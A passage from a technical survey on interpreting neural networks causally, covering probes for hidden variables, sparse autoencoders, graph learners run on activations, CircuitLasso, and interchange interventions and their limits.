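A language model's input has no separate column for each variable, so researchers usually probe the model for the values of variables that the text describes only indirectly. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million short programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. Each training text contained the initial grid, the final grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions, such as moving forward or turning left, but not the intermediate grids. In the world graph, each grid depends on the previous grid and the latest action, so the intermediate grids are hidden variables in a chain.

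Probes read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action. But a good enough probe could find the actions in the hidden states and work out the robot's state from them. Jin and Rinard therefore trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels from a world in which the actions had swapped meanings, so that "turn right", for example, made the robot turn left. These labels are just as hard to compute from the text, so a probe that does all the computation itself should predict both sets equally well. If probes predict the real labels more accurately, the language model must have done some of the computation.

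The table gives approximate results for the most powerful probe, a network with two hidden layers.

| States probed | Real rules | Swapped rules | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 6 to 10 actions | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 58% | 51% | 7 points |

The raw accuracies are misleading because the second row has the higher accuracy, but the language model's contribution there is only half as large. This is probably because the probe can easily compute a state one or two actions from the start. The training data included the states in the first row as final grids but never showed those in the second row. The difference also stayed positive when Jin and Rinard trained the probe on one group of states and tested it on the other, which serves as a held-out control.

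The result depends on choosing good alternative rules. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", the difference was around zero, because the robot's path is then usually a mirror image of the real one and the labels are very similar. They regard one positive result from a valid comparison as sufficient, and a null result as inconclusive. They add that alternative rules are hard to construct outside artificial worlds.

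These probes recover the values of hidden variables, an important part of a represented graph. The researchers supplied the arrows between the grids. The experiment doesn't test whether the model computes each state from the one before, or whether changing its estimate of one state would change the later ones.

### Causal direction in hidden states and in answers

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, probed language models for a causal arrow itself. They tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions from CLADDER, a causal reasoning benchmark. The text of these questions contradicts common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense identified the text-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes/No answers were right only 35%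 to 52.5% of the time.

Probes with shuffled labels were 30 to 36 points less accurate, so the probe's capacity can't explain the whole result. But the items came in pairs, with one asking whether c causes e and the other whether e causes c. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label was partly confounded with the format of the question, so a probe could do well by detecting the format.

Ding and Zhang therefore wrote controlled items that separate direct effects from common causes and mere correlation. In a model with 14 billion parameters, both the probe and the model's stated answers were correct on all of these items, so the best-controlled items show no gap between the two. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six kinds of item out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them dropped to 8%, while the stated answers were still all correct. Probes trained on one phrasing of the questions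 averaged only 67% accuracy on other phrasings. A probe for causal direction in general should also work on kinds of items and phrasings left out of its training.

Whether a model fails to express the answer also depends on how the question is asked. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% on Yes/No questions about whether c caused e, but 99% when it had to choose between the two arrows as options A and B. An overseer who relied on the Yes/No answers would therefore underestimate what the model could report.

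Ding and Zhang also edited the hidden states. Removing the direction that separates the paired questions reduced the difference between the model's predictions for them by 96%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But changing the state's value along that direction didn't reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. However, this edit was in a late layer, where the state may already contain the other question's answer, which weakens the evidence.

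The text of every question includes the evidence about causal direction, so success shows that a model can keep track of a causal claim it has just read. It does not show whether the model learned a causal graph from its training data.

### A common cause inside a tiny transformer

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied transformers with 4,051 parameters, small enough to trace from the embeddings to the output. The transformers predict sequences of three-token groups. In each group, a parent variable X takes one of two values at random, and each of its two children copies that value with probability p. The three tokens appear in random order, so the network can't represent the graph simply by attending to a fixed position, as the networks of Nichani and colleagues could.

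If both children come first, the network has to infer the parent. With p = 0.8, one child with value + makes it 80% likely that the parent is + too. A second + child raises this to 16/17, or about 94%, while a − child brings it back to 50%. In log-odds, each child adds or subtracts

$$\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The networks learned three sets of tokens, each with its own p. For one set, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the parent after both children. The 45 trained networks still predicted the parent fairly well in these cases, but their log-odds were below the correct 2λ.

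After the attention layer, one direction in the activations encodes the network's estimate of the parent. It is positive if the children favour +, negative if they favour −, and zero if they disagree, and it has the same size for one child as for two that agree. The final normalisation step then makes the estimate larger for two agreeing children than for one, because it divides the activations by their overall size, which is smaller after two children.

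Mohammadpour and Franke then moved the activations along this direction. If the network uses it as a belief about the parent, the prediction for the unseen second child should change by the amount Bayes's rule requires. With p = 0.8, an 80% belief that the parent is + implies a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance that the second child is +. Resetting the belief to 50% should lower that chance to 50%. Across a range of edits, the prediction changed with the belief approximately as the rule requires.

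This goes beyond decoding, since the network uses the variable to make its predictions. But it doesn't establish which way the arrows point. The fork Y₁ ← X → Y₂ and the chain Y₁ → X → Y₂ are Markov equivalent, so the training data fit both. Mohammadpour and Franke say their setup can't recover the parent's exact causal role.

### Readable before it is used

In larger models, a direction that a probe can read may have little influence on the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured both readability and influence during the training of six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The tasks tested whether a model gave a designated answer despite distractions or a misleading prior, and did not involve causal graphs.

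After 1,000 training steps, at the first checkpoint, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the variable. In the largest model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the full training run.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the difference was within the range expected from chance. In four of the others, all early in training, the probe's direction moved the output away from the right answer, and in one it moved the output towards it. About two of 48 would cross the cutoff of two standard deviations by chance, so there is little evidence that the direction ever helped. A partial replication on two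 OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

Training may contribute little to the early readability. The first checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps, so the experiment lacks a control with random weights. A variable that is readable before the model can do the task might be a visible feature of the prompt.

The edits are also a narrow test of whether the network uses the variable. A probe finds the direction that best separates the labels, but the network may rely on a different direction that carries the same information, or on several directions together. Xun reports that stronger edits along the probe's direction didn't help, but the experiment didn't try other directions chosen for their effect on the output. It therefore shows that an accurate probe doesn't tell an overseer where to intervene, but leaves open whether the network uses the variable at all.

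## Running graph learners on a network's activations

A probe needs labelled examples of the variable it detects, and the vault's owner has none for T. A graph learner such as NOTEARS needs no labels, only a table with one column per variable. The owner could run the predictor on thousands of videos, record its activations in such a table, and learn a graph from it. But she first has to decide which numbers to use as columns.

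### Choosing the variables

Single neurons make poor variables because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations h of a layer as a longer list z in which most entries are zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to h, while a penalty (or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries) holds most of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in activation space. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs that turn the 768 activations of each layer of GPT-2 small into 32,768 features. One feature in the last layer responds to words that end in "-self". In the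 sentence "He said that himself was hungry", its value at "himself" is 1.35, which falls to 0 if the word is changed to "him".

Features like this look like ready-made variables, but accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that each feature matches one concept. Suppose the vault predictor's activations are h = Du + Tv for two fixed directions u and v. The same activations are also equal to

$$(D+T)\,\frac{u+v}{2} + (D-T)\,\frac{u-v}{2},$$

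so an autoencoder could use D + T and D − T as its features and reconstruct h perfectly. Sparsity favours D and T here, with 1 nonzero entry on average against 1.73. But Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point out that ordinary SAEs have no general guarantee of finding the right features.

Causal representation learning studies when hidden variables, and the graph between them, can be recovered from mixtures like h. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) reviews the main theorems. For linear mixtures, one dataset per hidden variable, in which an intervention cuts that variable off from its causes, is enough to determine the whole graph, and each variable up to its scale and its place in the list. If the interventions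 only alter a variable's dependence on its causes, each recovered variable may be mixed with its ancestors, and the data determine only which variables are ancestors of which. Without interventions or further assumptions, some of the mixing cannot be undone.

To use the first of these results, the owner would need one set of videos in which somebody tampered with the camera at random and another in which somebody removed the diamond at random. She would not have to label individual videos, but she would still have to find out which variable was T, because the theorem leaves the variables unnamed.

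Joshi and colleagues use data that are easier to get. Their sparse shift autoencoder takes pairs of inputs, subtracts one input's activations from the other's, and looks for a linear code in which each difference has as few nonzero entries as possible. If two videos differ only in D, the difference has one nonzero entry in the code (D, T) but two in the code (D + T, D − T). Nobody has to know which concepts differ in which pair. Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, if:

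- the activations are a linear function of the concepts;
- the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there are at most as many of these concepts as activations;
- the differences between the pairs span the whole space of varying concepts;
- for any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first and not the second, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The vault violates the last assumption because D and T are yes-or-no variables. When both change, either D + T or D − T stays the same, so the wrong code needs one entry where the right code needs two. If more pairs differ in both variables than in just one, the wrong code is sparser.

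Joshi and colleagues tested their method on the language model Gemma-2-2B by measuring how strongly the recovered features correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. On a simple dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, while the best ordinary SAE scored 0.58. The advantage was much smaller on some realistic data, with scores of 0.76 against 0.74 for questions about truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusals.

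A network's predictions don't determine which variables to use either. In a language model, the probability of the next token y after a text x is proportional to $e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}$, where f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is a vector for the token. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix M, and every g(y) by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Conversely, *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models give the same probabilities, a linear map relates their hidden states within the subspace that affects the output. Outside that subspace, the hidden states can differ in any way.

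So one network's final state might have the coordinates (D, T) and another's (D, D + T), even though both make the same predictions. Because D and T are independent, a graph learner would draw no arrow between the first network's coordinates, but it would draw one between the second's. Some properties stay the same when the coordinates change. Marconato and colleagues show that, under a condition on the relevant subspaces, if a linear probe on one model's hidden state can predict that model's answer to a follow-up question, the same is true of every model with the same next-token probabilities.

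### What an arrow between activations means

Even with the right variables, a graph learner can return an arrow that doesn't exist in the network. Suppose an input has two independent properties, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with variance 1, and a layer computes two features side by side:

$$A = s_1, \qquad B = s_1 + s_2.$$

The recorded values satisfy B = A + $s_2$, where $s_2$ is independent of A and has the same variance. This is what a system with the arrow A → B and equal noise variances would produce. NOTEARS would return that arrow, and so would LiNGAM if the two properties are non-Gaussian. But setting A to zero inside the network would leave B unchanged, because the network computes B from the input.

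The usual guarantees fail here because an SCM gives each variable its own independent noise, and a network's activations have no such noise. The same input always produces the same activations, so all the randomness comes from the choice of inputs, and the input is a common cause of every feature. Anything missing from the table can be a further hidden cause, including the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Features in a single layer also can't affect each other, since the network computes them in parallel. Any arrow a graph learner draws between them must therefore describe something other than one feature's effect on another.

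The learned graph could describe the world. If three features track D, T and C, their values are approximate records of the vault, and a learner might correctly find D → C ← T. The result is then an estimate of the world graph, with the usual limits. But the learner would find the same graph in a network that estimated the three variables separately and encoded no relation between them, so finding it isn't evidence that the network represents the graph.

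*Glyph* (2026) applies DAGMA to concept activations from clinical data, along with age, sex, smoking, heavy drinking and body mass index. The analysis standardises every variable, which removes the differences in variance that linear methods of this kind depend on to infer the directions of the arrows, so those directions are especially doubtful. *Glyph* presents the graph as exploratory and lists confounding and thresholding among the risks.

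### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, made a stronger claim for a graph of this kind. They wanted to find out which features of GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers, influence which others during reasoning. For each of three question sets, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on 300 questions, record the activations at layer 12 and average them over the words of each question.
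2. Train an SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active for each question.
3. Put the values of the 64 most frequently active features in a table C, with one row per question.
4. Fit a matrix W of arrow weights so that C ≈ CW, with a sparsity penalty and an acyclicity penalty.

The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows. To test them, Meherab and colleagues removed each of the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and compared the effect with that of removing a random feature. The average ratio was 5.65, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features. They conclude that the graph identifies features with large causal effects.

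The formula for the effect of removing feature i does not support this conclusion. If $N_i$ is the set of features j with $W_{ij}$ above 0.01, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \left\lVert [CW]_j^{\,c_i = 0} - [CW]_j \right\rVert_1,$$

where $[CW]_j$ is the fitted model's prediction of feature j for all the questions, and the superscript means that column i of C has been set to zero. The removal therefore takes place in the fitted linear model, and GPT-2 doesn't run at any point. Setting column i to zero changes the prediction of feature j by exactly $W_{ij}$ times feature i's values. Since the feature values are never negative, the formula simplifies to

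$$\Delta_i = (\text{total activation of feature } i) \times (\text{average weight of its arrows}).$$

The score depends only on W and the table used to fit W, so it would be just as high if every arrow had arisen by chance from the 300 questions.

Removing one of these features in GPT-2 itself would have no effect on the other 63, because all 64 are in layer 12. A real test would have to measure the effect on a later layer or on the model's answer.

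Features without outgoing arrows also inflate the score. Their effect is zero, so the calculation replaces it with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, and then caps the ratio at 10. If 52% of the random features had no arrows and all other features had equal effects, the score would be

$$0.52 \times 10 + 0.48 \times 1 \approx 5.7,$$

which is about the published value. Meherab and colleagues report that many ratios do hit the cap for this reason. They infer that the published score is a lower bound, and suggest drawing the random features only from those with arrows. That change would replace many of the tens with ordinary ratios, so the score would more likely fall than rise.

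The results for LogiQA, one of the three question sets, are another warning sign. Its questions rely on a separate passage of text, which the experiment left out, so the prompts were almost empty. LogiQA still had the highest score (5.77), and Meherab and colleagues interpret its chain-like graph as a sign of sequential deduction. Random features scored 1.032 on all three sets, which suggests that their score didn't depend on the graphs.

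The graphs may even contain cycles. Meherab and colleagues attribute their penalty on cycles, tr $e^{W \circ W}$ − 64, to DAGMA, but it comes from NOTEARS, according to the formulas in *Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation* (2026). NOTEARS raises the penalty's weight until the penalty's value is around 10⁻⁸. Meherab and colleagues kept the weight fixed, and the value stayed near 5 × 10⁻⁴. A cycle of two arrows with small weights a and b has a value of about a²b², so two opposite arrows of weight 0.15 could remain in the graph at that value. Both would be far above the 0.01 cutoff for counting as an arrow.

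At best, then, the method could recover part of the world graph behind the questions, if the features encode the right variables. It can't recover GPT-2's computation graph, and the test provides no evidence about any graph that GPT-2 represents.

### Taking direction from the layers

Yin and colleagues avoid several of these problems with their method, CircuitLasso, which looks for the computation graph between components in different layers. A later layer can't affect an earlier one, so the architecture fixes the direction of every possible arrow and rules out cycles. With the components' activations in the rows of a matrix X, the method solves

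$$\min_A \lVert X - A^\top X \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \text{ unless } i \text{ comes before } j.$$

The problem splits into separate regressions of each component on the earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero (the Lasso). It is convex, so it has no poor local optima. Yin and colleagues add that the order of the variances can't bias the edge directions, because the method doesn't learn direction from the data.

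Yin and colleagues say they do not rely on identifiability theorems, because activations are deterministic and the model omits some of each component's causes. They therefore read the result as a rough map of which components influence which others, and warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects.

False arrows are still possible. If feature A from the earlier example were in layer 3 and B in layer 4, B might get $s_1$ directly from layer 2, since transformers carry earlier results forward alongside each new layer's output. If the table left out the component in layer 2, the regression would still give A → B a weight of about 1. Including that component would not necessarily help, because its values would be identical to A's and we could not tell from the data which of them B depends on.

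Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose *circuits*, the connections that produce a particular behaviour, are known. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how replacing one component's activations would change the output, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate version. SHD and run time are averages over 17 tasks, and precision and recall are averages over the 16 fully synthetic ones.

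| Method | SHD | Run time | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 0.51 | 0.30 |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. A nonlinear version lowered the average SHD to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

These circuits are tiny, so a low SHD is easy to get. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 arrows in total, so an empty graph would have 3.3 errors per circuit on average. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. CircuitLasso found about 23 of the 53 arrows and added 7 false ones, and in four circuits it found none of the true arrows. The remaining task is more realistic and involves choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The averages imply that CircuitLasso made about 16 errors on it, compared with about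 12 for EAP.

Yin and colleagues then applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true graph. They had 8,551 sentences, but each feature has 32,768 possible parents in the previous layer, so the result depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. Some of the paths make sense, such as one that connects features for "-self" in every layer from 8 to 12.

Another path leads from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger or thirst in layer 9, although hunger normally comes before eating. The path may still be correct, because the arrows show the order of computation, not of events in the world. But Yin and colleagues regard an arrow from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" as spurious, and suggest that the two concepts occurred together in many sentences.

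They also removed features from GPT-2 itself and measured the effect on its judgement of whether a sentence is grammatical. The features in the learned circuit mattered about as much as those found by a slower method based on interventions. This is evidence about GPT-2's features, but they removed single arrows only in the fitted linear model, so that test has the same weakness as the one for Causal Concept Graphs.

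In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that arrows between SAE features may predict poorly even if they come from the network's exact derivatives. Li studied small language models, using SAEs that keep only the k largest features at each position. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A graph of derivatives misses this because it assumes that the same features stay active. On one pair of SAEs, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Selecting the k largest features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121.

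The corrected graph was nevertheless worse at predicting the language model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Li also found that graphs changed considerably between SAEs trained from different random starting points, mostly because of features just below the cutoff. In an SAE that keeps every positive feature, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the change in the next layer, compared with 73% to 84% in the others.

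### Concepts in image generators

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Early steps settle the overall layout, and later ones add detail. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three noise levels of the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, then ran the PC algorithm on the features. For pictures of cats, the resulting graph connects a high-noise feature for the whole face to medium-noise features for parts of the face, and connects those to low-noise features for the eyes and mouth.

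Kong and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. It assumes that each broader concept is an *effect* of the finer ones below it, as a bicycle results from a suitable arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. The theorem states that a sufficiently sparse model recovers every concept separately, up to an invertible change of its values, if:

- the image contains full information about the concepts;
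- the probability densities are smooth;
- the distribution of the finer concepts varies enough with the broader ones;
- each finer concept contributes to a set of broader concepts that have no other component in common.

The last condition excludes concepts that always occur together. If every picture of a knight also shows a horse, a model will learn a single knight-and-horse concept.

Nobody can check these conditions for the concepts in real photographs. The assumed direction is also debatable, since a wheel is part of a bicycle, not a cause of it in the ordinary sense. The order is reversed in the generator, where the broader features come first.

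Kong and colleagues tested the features by changing them during generation. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the entire face, while strengthening an eye feature changed only the eyes. They also switched off the most active feature at each noise level on 10,000 prompts and measured how different the image looked. The difference was 0.220 at high noise, 0.020 at medium noise and 0.002 at low noise.

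These are interventions in the real generator, so they show that features at noisier steps have broader effects. But they don't test particular arrows, such as one from the face feature to an eye feature, which would require changing the face feature and measuring the eye feature.

Kong and colleagues also report that the graph becomes too dense to interpret or too sparse to explain the image, depending on how many features the SAE keeps active. They had no known graph to help them choose the number of active features.

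These features, unlike those in Causal Concept Graphs, come from different stages of the computation, so some can affect others. PC might therefore recover part of the generator's computation graph, but the prompt and the initial noise are common causes of all the features and can produce false arrows.

### The structure of stories

Chen and colleagues tested their own method, CREATOR, on the hidden states of language models. CREATOR assumes that the observed values are a fixed linear mixture of a few hidden variables, and that these variables follow a linear SCM in which at most one noise term is Gaussian. It needs data from at least as many environments as hidden variables. All the environments must have the same graph, but the strengths of the effects must vary enough between them.

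CREATOR first looks for a combination of the observed numbers that, in every environment, is independent of the residuals from regressing the data on it. By the theorem behind LiNGAM, such a combination must be a hidden variable with no causes. CREATOR removes this variable's influence and repeats the search, which gives a causal order. It then uses the variation between environments to delete unnecessary arrows. With unlimited data, this recovers the graph exactly, though some variables may remain mixed with certain parents.

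Chen and colleagues tested CREATOR on short stories written by GPT-4 and DeepSeek, 900 in each of three styles (news, fairy tales and plain text). Every story had a background, a condition and an ending, and they assumed that each part affects all the later ones, which gives three arrows in the causal graph. They ran the stories through six other language models, compressed each model's final hidden states to 30 numbers per story, and applied CREATOR. Across the six models, it found 15 of the 18 expected arrows, while an earlier method, LiNGCReL, found 8.

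The expected graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so this test does not reward a method for correctly leaving arrows out. A method that always drew all three arrows, with directions set by a random ordering of the variables, would get 9 of 18 right on average. Six independent random orderings would get at least 15 right less than 1% of the time, but the six models processed the same stories, so their results are not independent. CREATOR's hidden variables are also unnamed, so Chen and colleagues matched them to the parts of the story by training a small network to predict each variable from keywords.

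The assumption that three variables determine the hidden states is too simple, because hidden states also encode vocabulary, style and much else. If the result holds up, it is best understood as a partial recovery of the world graph, which here describes how the stories were written. The method could succeed even if the language models never used the relations between background, condition and ending. All six models were fully trained, and without an untrained network for comparison, it is unclear how much of the structure comes from the stories' wording alone.

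## Testing a proposed causal model by intervening inside the network

The graph learners in the previous section mostly used passive records of a network's activations, but a researcher can also set any activation to any number, rerun the rest of the computation and read off the result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that the usual difficulties with unobserved variables in causal inference therefore don't arise. A network's computation graph is still too large to explain much, so they write down a much simpler causal model and test whether the network behaves like it.

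The test relies on causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if each intervention on the model's variables has a matching intervention on the network's activations, and the two always produce the same output.

### One interchange intervention

Suppose a network adds three digits, a + b + c. The candidate model first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and the hypothesis is that the activations at some location L in the network encode S. Geiger and colleagues test this by swapping activations between two inputs:

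1. Run the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3). The network and the model both output 6.
2. Run the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. In the model, S is now 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones. In the model, set S to 9 and leave c at 3, which gives 12.

If the network also outputs 12, it passes. This is an interchange intervention, and many researchers call it activation patching. One pass proves little, because other hypotheses about L may predict the same output. Each digit of this source input is 3 higher than in the base input, so the sum of any two digits gives the same prediction. A different source input separates the hypotheses:

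| What L encodes | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

The hypothesis has to hold for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the candidate model give the same output after the swap.

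Unlike a probe, this test doesn't detect information that the network carries but doesn't use. L might also contain a copy of c, but if the rest of the network never uses that copy, swapping it has no effect.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The labels came from a known algorithm that combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and it partly matched simplified versions of the algorithm. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match.

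### Learning where a variable is

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so that no group of neurons corresponds to it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

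and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ encodes p. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping p should turn the answer to "true". But replacing $h_1$ with its source value of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

The two neurons are a rotated copy of the inputs, by 20 degrees, and p lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping only the part of the activations along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), and the sum is 0.08, which means "true". In general, if the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

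$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns Q by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, it performs the swap, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the candidate model's. It then adjusts Q to reduce the difference, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The learned directions are the alignment map, which translates between activations and the candidate model's variables.

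The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of directions, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS also assumes that each variable has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and that the remaining directions don't affect the behaviour. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method that instead trains the network itself to implement a given causal model.

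Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate model has one variable for whether each pair matches. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. Guessing would give about 0.50. These scores come from the same data that DAS used to learn the directions.

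A perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has computed the variable. In a BERT model that compares sentences differing in one word, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "animal". But a second search split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network was apparently storing the two words rather than their relation. The same search on the small network found that its subspace for "the first two match" did not contain the identity of the first object.

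The digit example can produce the same illusion. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three neurons and adds all three in its last step, so it never computes a + b separately. If DAS swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the base activations (1, 2, 3) still become (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, as the candidate model requires. Swaps along (0, 1, 1)/√2 would match a model that computes b + c first just as perfectly.

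### What the owner of the vault would need

In the vault example, the candidate model is D → C ← T, and interchange interventions would make the edits described in the opening section. For instance, if the diamond is gone and the camera is working normally in the base video, inserting the estimate of T from a video with a faked feed should make a diamond appear in the predicted image.

The owner must know T for the source videos to calculate the expected results, so DAS requires labels, just as a probe does. She also has to propose T before she can test for it. CircuitLasso searches recorded activations for unknown arrows, but an interchange intervention only tests a graph that someone has supplied. A network could therefore pass every test of D and T while also relying on a variable missing from the graph, such as a second camera.

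A pass would show that the network uses its estimates of D and T to predict the image as the world graph requires. An arrow between D and T would be harder to confirm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a nested intervention that could test for one by swapping D, recording the resulting activations for T, and inserting those into another run. If thieves usually fake the feed after taking the diamond, the world graph contains D → T. But a network that estimates both variables separately from earlier frames would fail the nested test, even if both estimates were accurate, because the test only detects whether the network computes T from D.

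### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, essentially any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
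- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

In the digit example, such a map can make the network pass the test even though the map itself does the addition. Suppose a layer gives every input its own pattern of activations, with no other structure. The map can look up which input produced a pattern and return a + b for it. When the test changes a + b from 3 to 9, the map returns the pattern for (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs the correct sum for that input.

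Sutter and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent finds maps like this. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network and repeated the experiment with four objects. Linear maps had found the two comparisons in early layers but not in the third. The nonlinear maps found them in every layer and reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate model had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. On randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task, the nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

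One response is to allow only linear maps with few dimensions. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. So linear maps partly reflect what the model learned in training. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps can perform part of the task themselves. Geiger and colleagues had already found that DAS could raise the IIA of a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. Linear maps can also miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

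Another reply is to test the map on interventions it has not seen. The 100% score on random models already came from new sentences, but they were of the same kind as the training sentences. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A convincing test therefore needs inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit the map, and an untrained network for comparison.

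### Many explanations of one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network is small enough for a program to check very large numbers of explanations one by one.

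They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

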